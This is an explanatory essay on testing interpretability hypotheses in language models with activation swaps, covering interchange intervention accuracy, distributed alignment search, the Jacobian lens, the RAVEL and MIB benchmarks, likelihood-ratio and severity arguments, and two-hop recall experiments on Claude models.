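Here *N*(*bᵢ*, *sᵢ*) is the network's output on base *bᵢ* after it receives the tested variable's value from source *sᵢ*, and *H*(*bᵢ*, *sᵢ*) is the causal model's output after the same change. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all *n* pairs. If the network gives the predicted output on 90 of 100 pairs, the IIA is 0.9. If every source is identical to its base, the swaps change nothing, and IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the causal model agree.

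IIA is the swap success rate over all pairs in a test set, which can include pairs where the causal model predicts no change. If the tested variable is whether an addition carries a one, two random additions will often either both carry or both not carry. The causal model then predicts the base input's original answer, so a swap at an irrelevant site counts as a success. A reported IIA is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs required a different answer.

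### How much of the activation to exchange

The simplest choice is to replace the whole activation at a site, but for the country test this often replaces too much. In the middle layers, the final position may hold both the country and the requested attribute, so swapping the whole activation would give "Mandarin" even if the hypothesis is right.

Exchanging the output of a single attention head or MLP layer is narrower, but one component can also carry several variables. When GPT-2 small performs the name-completion task, four heads reduce the score of the repeated name. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), describes earlier evidence that these heads carry both the identity of that name and its position. Exchanging a head's entire output would therefore transfer both.

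A variable can also be spread over many of the numbers in an activation, each of which contributes to other variables as well. Researchers then exchange a subspace, meaning the part of the activation that lies along a chosen set of directions. If the columns of a matrix *Q* are *k* perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is

*h*_new = *h*_base + *QQ*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base)

Multiplying by *Q*ᵀ gives the difference between the two activations along each of the *k* directions, and multiplying by *Q* turns these differences into a vector that is added to the base activation. Everything perpendicular to those directions keeps its base value.

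The standard way to find such a subspace is distributed alignment search (DAS). It starts from random directions, performs swaps on a set of training pairs, and adjusts the directions, but not the network's weights, to make the predicted outputs more likely. Because the directions are adjusted to produce those outputs, success on the training pairs is weak evidence that the subspace is right, so researchers measure IIA on new pairs. A learned subspace can still score well on new pairs even if the network doesn't normally use it in the way the hypothesis claims.

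### A direction for each word

Researchers can also obtain the directions without training them on swaps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) do this with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. They applied it mainly to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The method measures how an activation affects what the model is disposed to say, now or later in the text. Suppose we nudge the residual stream slightly at one position in layer ℓ. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the stream in the final layer, both at that position and at later ones. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

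*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t′* / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*, for all positions *t′* ≥ *t*

The Jacobian is averaged across contexts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes an activation's general tendency to bring out a word with effects specific to that prompt. The model produces the logits by multiplying the final stream by an unembedding matrix *W*_U, which has one row per token. The product *W*_U*J*_ℓ therefore also has one row per token, and the row for "France" is the direction for "France" at layer ℓ. An activation that points strongly along this direction tends, across contexts, to make the model say "France" at some point.

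An older method, the logit lens, applies *W*_U directly to the middle layers, which assumes that every layer represents words the same way. *J*_ℓ corrects for changes between layers, and Gurnee and colleagues used it to read meaningful words from earlier layers. Each direction belongs to a single token, so the method must be extended to handle names and phrases that take several tokens.

To exchange France for China, let *V* be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for "France" and "China". The swap has three steps:

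1. Read the activation's coordinates along the two directions, *c* = *V*†*h*, where *V*† is the pseudoinverse of *V*.
2. Exchange the two numbers in *c*. Call the result σ(*c*).
3. Write the difference back into the activation:

*h*_new = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*)

Suppose an activation has three numbers, *h* = (3, 0.5, 2), where the first axis is the direction for France and the second is the direction for China. The coordinates are *c* = (3, 0.5), so σ(*c*) = (0.5, 3) and the difference σ(*c*) − *c* is (−2.5, 2.5). Multiplying by *V* places these numbers on the first two axes, which gives (−2.5, 2.5, 0). Adding that to *h* gives (0.5, 3, 2). The France and China values have been swapped, and the third number, which stands for everything else, has not changed.

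When two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, we can read the coordinate along each one by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and summing the results (the dot product). Directions for real words are rarely perpendicular. France and China are both countries, so their directions may well overlap, and each dot product then includes a contribution from the other word. Suppose the direction for China is (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead. The dot products for *h* are 3 for France and 2.2 for China, but most of that 2.2 comes from the overlap with France.

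The pseudoinverse finds the amounts of the two directions that together reproduce the activation's part in their plane. Here those amounts are 2.625 of France and 0.625 of China:

2.625 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.625 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 0.5, 0)

Exchanging them gives *h*_new = (2.2, 2.1, 2). The dot products are now 2.2 for France and 3 for China, so they have swapped exactly. If we had used the dot products as coordinates in the same formula, the result would have been (2.68, 1.14, 2), and France would still have been ahead, with a dot product of 2.68 to China's 2.52.

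This kind of swap needs no source prompt, because both coordinates come from the base run. The causal model still supplies the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues made the same France-to-China exchange at every position, across a band of middle layers, in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. If later layers read the country from this direction, all three answers should change to those for China, and they did. Over a wider set of concepts, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials.

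A swap from a source prompt inserts the value that the network computed for China, whereas a lens swap can insert China only as strongly as the base run represented France. If the model barely represents France along its lens direction, the lens swap changes little, so its failure to change the answer does not show that the country is unimportant to it.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

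A swap that produces "Beijing" might also have changed things that should stay the same under the hypothesis. To detect this, researchers need prompts for which the predicted output is the original answer.

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset built around this double requirement. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. Suppose a method identifies part of an activation as encoding a city's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is "Tokyo is a large city". Swapping that part from the source into the base should change the output to "Asia". If the same swap is made in "People in Paris speak", the output should still be "French". The Tokyo sentence doesn't prompt for any attribute, so there is no finished answer for the swap to copy.

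The two requirements give two scores:

- Cause is the share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the source's value.
- Iso is the share of swaps after which the other attributes keep the base's value.

The overall score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. A method that changed nothing would score 0 for Cause and 100 for Iso, and one that always changed everything would score the reverse. Both would average 50, so 50 is the baseline for comparing results.

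Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B by swapping activations at the last token of the entity's name, and reported each method's score at its best layer. On entities not seen in training, swapping the full activation scored 40.5 and DAS scored 56.5. A version of DAS trained on both requirements at once scored highest, with 60.1 on new entities and 65.6 on new sentence templates, though these scores are not far above 50. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause scores and lowered Iso scores.

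Some attributes were much harder to separate than others. With ordinary DAS, swapping the subspace for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62 per cent of the time. Training on both requirements largely fixed this. But country and language stayed entangled under all five methods that learned from labelled examples, while language and continent could be separated.

A low score may mean that the causal model is wrong. RAVEL treats country and language as parallel attributes of a city, whereas the causal model behind the Beijing prediction looks up the language from the country. If Llama2-7B works that way, setting Paris's country to Japan should also change its language to Japanese, so even a perfect swap of the country would lose points on Iso. Huang and colleagues suggest that attributes which resist separation reveal how a model organises its knowledge. We can't tell from a low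 score alone whether the method has missed the variable or the network has no such separate variable.

### A common benchmark

MIB extends this kind of test to more tasks and models. One of its two tracks concerns the components that a behaviour depends on. In the other, researchers submit a site, a way of converting its activation into new coordinates and back, and a list of the coordinates that supposedly hold a given variable. The benchmark performs the swaps and, on most tasks, reports IIA averaged over layers and for the best layer. It uses only examples where the model answers both prompts correctly, and it includes a private test set.

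Its multiple-choice task distinguishes two variables that a careless swap would confuse. A typical prompt states that a box is brown and then asks for its colour:

A. gray, B. black, C. white, D. brown

The correct answer is D. The hypothesis is that the model works out the position of the correct option, here fourth, and then retrieves the letter at that position. The source prompt uses different letters, say K, R, T and W, and lists brown second, so its answer is R. If the hypothesis is right, transferring the position should make the model choose the second option in the base prompt and answer "B", which is the correct answer to neither prompt. Transferring the letter instead should make it answer "R".

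Mueller and colleagues report these percentages for Llama-3.1 8B in the best layer. The country column uses RAVEL's prompts. The output should change for half of them and stay the same for the other half, so an intervention that does nothing would again score about 50%.

| What the method exchanges | Position of the correct option | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 68 | 53 |
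| Selected features of a sparse autoencoder | 65 | 57 |
| Selected principal components (the directions of greatest variation) | 74 | 54 |
| Selected numbers in the original activation | 73 | 59 |
| A subspace learned by DAS | 91 | 64 |

DAS was the strongest method across the benchmark, which is unsurprising because it is the only one that builds its directions from the causal model's predictions. The others get their directions elsewhere and use those predictions, if at all, only to select among them. It was more surprising that sparse autoencoders gave no better units to swap than the raw activation values did, since researchers train them to split activations into meaningful features. The multiple-choice results are based on only about 100 training examples.

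The hypothesis had the least support in two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues proposed that models carry a one. For 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. If the swap moves only the carry from the second sum to the first, the answer should drop from 42 to 32, which is the answer to neither sum. None of the methods found convincing evidence of such a variable. Gemma-2 2B performed at chance, and DAS reached only about 65 per cent in Llama-3.1's best layer. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store one in a form that straight directions can't capture.

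Later entries explored the second possibility. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that added non-linear functions to DAS. For the country of a city in Llama-3.1, the best-layer score rose from 64 to 79 per cent. For the carry, the one variant the team tested did no better than ordinary DAS. Non-linear functions are flexible enough to compute a variable that the network itself never computes, so Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone attributes the gain to the network.

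### Testing each step of a longer hypothesis

The multiple-choice model has two steps, a position and then a letter. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) tested a longer chain of steps. In its stories, two characters each put something in a container and may not see what the other does. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the language model has to predict what Bob believes the bottle contains.

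In the causal model, the network labels the characters, objects and drinks by order of appearance. It uses the labels for Bob and the bottle to find the label for the drink, "first", and then uses that label to find the word "beer". Each step is called a lookback because the network uses a label as a pointer to information earlier in the text.

The last step shows how the researchers could test one variable at a time. Suppose the source story has tea and water in place of beer and coffee, and its question is about the second drink, so the answer is "water". The researchers copy the activation at the final position from this story into the base story, which has beer and coffee. The model should then answer "coffee", the second drink in the base story, if the activation holds the label "second", and "water" if it holds the word itself.

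In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, swaps in the middle layers produced the output predicted for the label, and swaps in later layers produced the output predicted for the word, as the causal model requires. The team used other pairs of stories to test the earlier step from characters and objects to drinks, and added a further lookback for stories in which one character watches the other. A hypothesis with several variables can therefore fail at one link and hold at the others, whereas a single swap of the finished answer would have tested only the last link.

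### Rival mechanisms, different answers

The same approach can compare several explanations of the same retrieval. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models recall which items go together in a list. Earlier research on short lists had pointed to a positional mechanism, much like the ordering labels in the belief stories. Gur-Arieh et al. also considered a lexical mechanism, in which the model finds an item through the word paired with it, and a reflexive mechanism, in which the model uses a pointer to the item itself.

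One swap can distinguish them, as this invented example shows. The base list is "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea, Sue loves cake", and the question is what Ann loves. The source list is "Sue loves jam, Tim loves cake, Ann loves tea, Pete loves pie", and the question is what Tim loves. The researcher copies the activation at the final position from the source to the base, at a layer before the model has retrieved the answer.

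| What the activation holds | What the model looks for in the base list | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|
| The position "second" | The food in the second pair | jam |
| The name "Tim" | The food that goes with Tim | tea |
| A pointer to "cake" | The word "cake" | cake |
| Nothing that the model uses | The food that goes with Ann | pie |

If the list had been in the same order in both prompts, the positional and lexical mechanisms would have predicted the same food, and a successful swap would have supported both equally. The reflexive mechanism predicts "cake", which is also the source's answer, so that output could come from either a pointer or a copied answer. To tell which, the researcher can remove "cake" from the base list. A copied answer should still appear, but a pointer would have no matching item to refer to.

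Across nine models and ten tasks of this kind, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the models use all three mechanisms. The positional mechanism works well near the beginning and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle as the list grows, so the models depend more on the other two there. A causal model combining all three mechanisms predicted the networks' next-token distributions with 95 per cent agreement. A researcher who tested only the positional prediction would have seen swaps fail in the middle of long lists, and might have concluded that they had intervened at the wrong site.

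## Why does a predicted output count for more than a lost one?

A result supports a hypothesis if it was more probable under that hypothesis than under its rivals. Damaging any site that matters will probably lower accuracy, so the loss is weak evidence about what the site carries. Few hypotheses predict that a model will answer "Beijing" to a question about the capital of France, so that answer is better evidence for one that does, though it doesn't favor that hypothesis over a rival that also predicts "Beijing".

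### One site, two hypotheses

Suppose a researcher is studying one site in a model that completes "The capital of France is". The country hypothesis is that the site encodes which country the prompt names and that later layers use this information. The general-role hypothesis is that the site affects the output without encoding the country, perhaps by keeping the residual stream in a range that later layers can process.

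The researcher damages the site and accuracy falls. Assume, purely for illustration, that this happens with probability 0.95 under the country hypothesis and 0.8 under the general-role hypothesis. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another, is

0.95 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.2

The researcher then swaps in the value for China, having written down "Beijing" beforehand. Assume that "Beijing" appears with probability 0.7 under the country hypothesis and 0.02 under the general-role hypothesis. The ratio is now

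0.7 ÷ 0.02 = 35

By Bayes' rule, we multiply our prior odds on the country hypothesis by the ratio. Someone who began at even odds would be 54 per cent confident if they saw only the loss of accuracy, and 97 per cent if they saw only the successful swap. Someone who began at odds of 1 to 20 would reach about 6 per cent after the loss and 64 per cent after the swap. It would take 21 independent losses of accuracy to raise the odds as much as one successful swap. Damaging the same site on 20 more prompts would not provide independent losses, because a general role would explain those losses too.

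The ratio of 35 depends mostly on the 0.02 probability of "Beijing" under the general-role hypothesis. If the swap were certain to work under the country hypothesis, the ratio would rise only to 50, but if the general-role hypothesis gave "Beijing" a probability of 0.2, the ratio would fall to 3.5. The probability could be that high when there are few possible answers, since a disturbed model that has to name a continent may well say "Asia". It also reaches 0.2 if the researcher looks at the output before making a prediction and would have accepted any of ten capitals, each with a 2 per cent chance.

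Failed tests are also evidence. If damage leaves accuracy unchanged, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 4 to 1 against the country hypothesis. If "Beijing" fails to appear after a swap, the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.98, or about 3 to 1 against. On these numbers, a degradation test that finds no loss counts slightly more against the country hypothesis than a failed swap does. But if backup components would hide the loss one time in five at a site that does carry the country, the 0.05 becomes 0.2 and finding no loss favours neither hypothesis.

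### A rival that also predicts "Beijing"

A third hypothesis is that the model has already looked up the capital and the site holds the finished answer. If the source prompt is "The capital of China is", this hypothesis and the country hypothesis give "Beijing" the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them stays at 1 however many such swaps the researcher runs.

The source prompt from the earlier example, "Most people in China speak", distinguishes them because "Beijing" is improbable if the site holds that prompt's finished answer. The table starts with equal confidence in all three hypotheses and uses the same invented probabilities.

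| Hypothesis | Probability of "Beijing", source asks for the capital | Confidence after "Beijing" | Probability of "Beijing", source asks for the language | Confidence after "Beijing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site carries the country | 0.7 | 49.3% | 0.7 | 94.6% |
| The site has a general role | 0.02 | 1.4% | 0.02 | 2.7% |
| The site holds the finished answer | 0.7 | 49.3% | 0.02 | 2.7% |

Changing the question still can't rule out the hypothesis that the site holds several recalled facts about China, including its capital. A precise prediction helps only against rival hypotheses that predict a different output. The 94.6 per cent is also a share among the three listed hypotheses, and adding a fourth that predicts the same word would lower it. It helps to list the rival hypotheses first, then look for a pair of prompts for which they predict different outputs.

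### Meehl on points and directions

The psychologist Paul Meehl made a related argument in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), observing that better experiments give a theory a harder test in physics but an easier one in psychology. A physical theory typically predicts a number, and more precise instruments narrow the range of results that agree with it.

A psychological theory typically predicts only that one group will score higher than another. But two groups of people almost always differ a little on any measure, so a large enough study will find some difference. Even if the theory has no merit, there is about an even chance that the difference will be in the predicted direction. Meehl and a colleague analysed data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, with 45 variables that included birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and found that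 91 per cent of the pairs of variables were significantly related. Meehl (1990) added that a theory that predicts a number is endangered by a significant departure from that number, whereas psychologists count a significant difference between groups in a theory's favour.

The prediction that accuracy will fall also specifies only a direction. Most sites have some path to the output, so removing one will usually shift the logits a little, and a test on enough prompts will detect the shift. A wrong hypothesis is more likely to pass this test than a directional test in psychology, because damaging a trained network is more likely to hurt its performance than to help.

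A predicted word is much harder to get by accident, but it isn't quite the kind of prediction Meehl admired, because running more swaps doesn't make the prediction of "Beijing" more specific. Testing only whether the predicted word appears more often than chance is another directional test. With enough swaps, a success rate of 3 per cent would be statistically significantly higher than a chance rate of 2 per cent.

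The causal model implies a success rate of 100 per cent, because the predicted word should follow every swap. Real swaps usually fall well short of that. A strict reader of Meehl would say that such results refute the causal model, while most researchers treat it as partly right. That is reasonable for a messy network, but then the researcher should say in advance how low a rate would count as failure.

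### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have given a worse result if the claim were false. Unlike a likelihood ratio, which uses only the result that occurred, severity also depends on what the researcher would have reported if the experiment had gone differently.

Suppose a researcher tries the France-to-China swap at 40 layers and reports the one where "Beijing" appeared. If each layer has an independent 2 per cent chance of producing the word by accident, the chance that at least one does is

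1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%

The reported swap has passed a much weaker test than a swap at a layer chosen in advance, even though the two results look equally good. Repeating the swap at the same layer on new prompts would restore most of the test's strictness.

To judge severity, we also need to know how the test would have come out if the claim were false, and a claim can be false in many ways. The swap from "The capital of China is" severely tests the country hypothesis against the alternative of a general role, but doesn't test it at all against the alternative of a finished answer. Calling a swap "severe" is therefore not very informative unless we name the error it would have caught.

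### Switches and dials

A radio's power switch only determines whether there is any sound, while each position of its tuning dial selects a different station. The philosopher James Woodward calls causes like the dial specific. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) explores Woodward's suggestion that specificity can clarify the distinction biologists draw between permissive and instructive causes. For example, the presence of a particular protein can trigger the formation of an entire body part. Biologists call this a permissive cause because it merely allows the process to go ahead.

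Degradation tests disable a site, so they cannot distinguish a site with a general role, which the model needs to give any answer, from one that determines which answer it gives. A swap replaces the site's activation with one from another prompt and checks whether the output changes to match. However, a single success covers only one alternative answer. Evidence that the site determines the answer would be that activations from prompts about China, Japan and Egypt produce "Beijing", "Tokyo" and "Cairo" respectively, which is a good reason to spread a fixed number of swaps over many countries.

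Specificity still doesn't identify the variable a site holds. The final position in the last layer is as specific as any site could be, since writing the right vector there can produce any word in the vocabulary, but it may hold only the finished answer. A specific cause is also no more necessary than a permissive one. A radio's tuner selects the station, but the radio can't play any station without power.

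### What would this prompt have produced?

The term "counterfactual swap" is contentious. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes interventional questions from counterfactual ones. Interventional questions concern how overwriting a site changes the output on average over a set of prompts. Counterfactual questions concern a single case, such as what the model would have output in the run that produced "Paris" if the site had held something else. The paper argues that activation patching supports answers to interventional questions, but that answers to counterfactual ones remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision.

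Their argument rests on a three-step recipe from Judea Pearl, which they apply to the Eiffel Tower prompt:

1. Abduction: work out from the observed run which background conditions led to "Paris".
2. Action: set the activation at layer 5 to its value from the Colosseum prompt.
3. Prediction: compute the new output with the background conditions held fixed.

They say that patching carries out the action but lacks the structural model that the other two steps need. They make the same criticism of interchange interventions. Counterfactual reasoning inspired this method, but it measures a regularity across pairs of inputs.

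A good reply to part of this is that a neural network has no hidden background of the kind a patient has. Abduction is hard in medicine because nobody can observe everything that affected a patient, or give the same patient the other drug. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats a trained network as a deterministic system whose only outside influence is its input, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same output. If that is right, there is nothing left to infer, and rerunning the Eiffel Tower prompt with the new vector gives exactly the logits that the model would have computed. Even if the model picks its words at random from those logits, a researcher can reuse the same random numbers.

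Joshi and colleagues leave some room for this reply. Their open questions include when activation patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers and whether anyone can construct tasks where the two provably give different results.

The objection has more force when the question is about a variable rather than a specific vector. The network's equations determine what the model would have output if a given vector had been at layer 5. To find what it would have output if it had taken the country to be China, the researcher must know how to write "China" into the activation without changing anything else. The equations don't specify which vectors count as "China", so the researcher has to supply that rule, and it may be wrong. Prompts that differ in one stated fact give some of the supervision that Joshi and colleagues ask for, because the researcher knows what changed in the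 input.

A swap with a predicted output shows exactly what this network would do on this prompt with this vector in place. Over many swaps, we can estimate how often the predicted word ranks first on prompts like those tested. These swaps do not show whether the vector represents only China, or whether the model would still have said "Paris" without this site. Joshi and colleagues endorse patching in both directions as one practical step towards showing necessity.

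Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often papers make claims stronger than their methods support. In a sample of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read that way. A language model did the initial coding under human oversight, and the result depended heavily on how it interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. The figure is a rough guide to wording, and Joshi and colleagues do not take it to mean that half the findings are unreliable.

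In "counterfactual swap", the word "counterfactual" describes only the inserted value. Calling the method an "interchange intervention" instead doesn't change the experiment or its conclusions.

### A rate over which swaps?

A swap success rate is an estimate, and we need to know what it estimates. Asiaee writes the target as

θ = E[ *Y*(*X*, *I*) ], with *X* drawn from *D* and *I* drawn from Π

Here *X* is an input, *I* is an intervention and *Y* is a score between 0 and 1. For a swap, *Y* is 1 if the predicted output appears and 0 otherwise. *D* is the distribution of inputs that the claim covers. Π is the distribution of interventions, which determines the sites the researcher changes, how much of each activation they replace and where the replacements come from. Papers often report θ without stating Π, and one of Asiaee's experiments shows how much Π can matter.

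He trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then compressed it by reducing one layer from 512 units to 256. To test whether the compressed network still worked like the original, he swapped the values of some remaining units between two images, making the same swap in both networks, and checked whether the two networks named the same digit. The columns below differ only in the chance of swapping each unit.

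| How the layer lost half its units | Agreement, 50% chance of exchange | Agreement, 10% chance of exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Removing those that varied least | 0.689 | 0.990 |
| Merging units by a learned formula | 0.559 | 0.984 |
| Removing units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 |

The same compressed network agrees with the original 69 per cent or 99 per cent of the time, depending on the swaps. Both figures are correct, but calling the network "99 per cent faithful" would be misleading without also reporting the 10 per cent.

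Asiaee also addresses the common habit of checking results as they come in and stopping when they look good. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. With enough checks, the chance that it excludes the true value at least once is well above 5 per cent. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any point.

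We can build such a sequence by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of θ. If a value is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. We can therefore rule out any value if the gambler betting against it reaches that multiple. When scores vary little, this method takes far fewer runs than the simplest one, which ignores the variation. Asiaee needed 64 runs with betting, and 1,141 with the simplest method, to establish that the variance-based network agreed with the original at least 90 per cent of the time under mild swaps.

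He then tested sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Restoring a set recovered 96 to 97 per cent of the normal logit difference on average. After 2,000 prompts, the margin of error was 7 percentage points with the simple method and half a point with betting. The three heads that copy the name did nearly as well as all 13, so a high recovery score is poor evidence that a proposed circuit is complete.

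These guarantees assume that the inputs are independent draws from *D*. They cover only one quantity chosen in advance, so a researcher who scans 32 layers and reports the best one must divide the permitted 5 per cent error among all 32 or test the chosen layer on new data. Asiaee says that the method solves an estimation problem but does not address identification. It can show that "Beijing" appears in at least a third of swaps, but not that the site represents the country. Meehl had warned psychologists against the same mistake of treating a tiny probability of statistical error as grounds for confidence in the theory.

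### An interval for 76 out of 192

The 76 successes in Gurnee and colleagues' 192 lens swaps amount to a rate of 39.6 per cent. A standard choice for a proportion like this is the Wilson interval:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

With *p* = 76/192, *n* = 192 and *z* = 1.96, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 32.9 to 46.6 per cent. Sampling error alone could not plausibly explain why the rate is so far above chance or so far below 100 per cent. Asiaee's simplest confidence sequence, which would let the researchers stop collecting data at any point, gives a much wider range at this sample size, about 20 to 59 per cent.

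The Wilson interval assumes that the swaps are independent, but swaps that share words are not. If a researcher exchanges France for China in questions about the capital, the language and the continent, all three trials use the same two directions. A poor direction for "China" could make all three fail together, so they provide less evidence than three trials with unrelated pairs of countries.

A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of swaps in each group and *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. For example, if the 192 swaps formed 64 groups of three with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor would be 2. That would leave the equivalent of 96 independent swaps, and the Wilson interval would widen to about 30 to 50 per cent. A researcher can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole groups of related swaps. When words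 recur in several pairs, the groups overlap, and the resampling has to allow for that.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios from all 192 swaps gives an absurd result. With the earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.02, 76 successes and 116 failures would favour the country hypothesis by more than 10⁵⁷ to 1, even though that hypothesis fits the data badly. A success probability of 0.7 implies about 134 successes. The ratio favours it only because the alternative, which implies about 4, fits far worse. Neither hypothesis covers a site that carries the concept on some prompts and not on others, which may be closer to the truth.

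### What damage can establish

A loss of accuracy after damage is good evidence that a site matters. The ratio of 1.2 is low because it compares two hypotheses under which the site matters. If damage lowered accuracy with probability 0.8 at a site with a general role and 0.05 at a site that plays no part in the answer, a loss would favour a general role over no role by 16 to 1.

Degradation tests also don't require the researcher to know what the site holds. The same code can ablate every layer, head and position in turn, and may reveal a site nobody had thought to test. Heimersheim and Nanda call such sweeps exploratory, and recommend starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one position, then moving on to smaller ones where there is an effect. Researchers can also sweep swaps across a network, but each sweep can test for only one variable.

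Corrupting components is also a more direct test of necessity than restoring them. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring one component at a time finds only the neuron, while corrupting one at a time finds every part of the circuit. Corruption is therefore the relevant test for a safety claim such as "the model can't do this without that component", although backup components can still hide a component's role.

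A degradation test can even involve a risky prediction. Once researchers have a complete hypothesis about a circuit, they can overwrite everything outside it with activations from other prompts and predict that the model will still give the right answer. If the circuit lacks an essential part, that outcome is unlikely, so success is informative in the same way as "Beijing" was. The test is more demanding for smaller circuits, since a "circuit" that contained the whole network would always pass. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda find it more impressive to recover 80 per cent of performance with 1 per cent of the components than 90 per cent with 10 per cent.

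## What have swaps shown about how models recall facts?

Researchers call "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" a two-hop prompt because the answer depends on an intermediate, Texas, that the prompt doesn't state. A language model that completes it with "Austin" may have retrieved the fact that Dallas is in Texas and then the capital of Texas. Or it may have learnt to output "Austin" when "capital" and "Dallas" appear together, without using Texas. If the model does use Texas, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer to "Sacramento".

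Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had broken the model's computation down into features, which often respond to a recognisable concept, and found a cluster of features for Texas and others for California. When they inhibited the Texas cluster and activated the California features, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as a step on this prompt, but we can't infer from one question how often models recall facts this way or how often the swap would fail.

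### Spiders and ants

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the lens swap, which exchanges an activation's strengths along the directions for two words. One of its prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the model's top prediction changed from "8" to "6".

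Animals have few possible leg counts, so a disturbed model might output "6" by accident. The broader test, on 50 two-hop prompts with known intermediates, is more convincing. The team chose each replacement at random from the same category, so they could not pick only the pairs that worked. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

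Assuming one trial per prompt, the 95 per cent Wilson intervals run from about 40 to 67 per cent for Haiku and from 56 to 81 per cent for the other two models. The experiment is therefore too small to show whether larger models are easier to redirect. But in all three models, changing an unspoken intermediate often changed the answer as predicted.

### Could the swap have inserted the answer?

The direction for "ant" might also partly encode "6", since the two often occur together. The swap would then push the model towards "6" directly, and the result wouldn't show whether the model had looked up how many legs an ant has.

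To check whether swapping the intermediates worked only through a trace of the answer, Gurnee and colleagues compared it with swapping the answers themselves, "8" for "6", at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. If so, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Among the successful trials, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier, so the model appears to use the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

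A second check used the arithmetic prompt "(4+17)\*2+7=", for which the model has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. Swapping 42 for 63 in Sonnet 4.5 made its top answer "70", which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 made it "133", which is 63 × 2 + 7. Both swaps inserted 63, so a trace of one particular answer in the direction for 63 couldn't produce both results. Later layers must have used 63 differently in each case.

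Lens swaps are also less open to the earlier objection that an activation from a source prompt may carry several recalled facts along with the country. A lens swap uses a fixed direction for the word, so it could carry recalled facts only if that direction overlapped with the directions for those facts.

### Which part of the concept matters?

A model's representation of China contains much more than the direction for the word "China". To find out which part affects the answer, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate without using the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates.

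They divided the result in two. One part is the closest match they could build by adding positive amounts of 25 lens directions. They call this the J-space component, and it typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance. Everything else is the remainder. They then ran swaps on 90 two-hop prompts:

| What the swap exchanged | Predicted answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
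| The J-space components | 61% |
| The remainders | 28% |
| The remainders, with the original J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The remainder makes up most of the representation but had less than half the effect. The method accounts for some of this advantage, because the lens finds directions that strongly affect the model's output. It doesn't explain the whole result, because a direction that makes the model more likely to output "France" has no built-in tendency to make it output "Paris".

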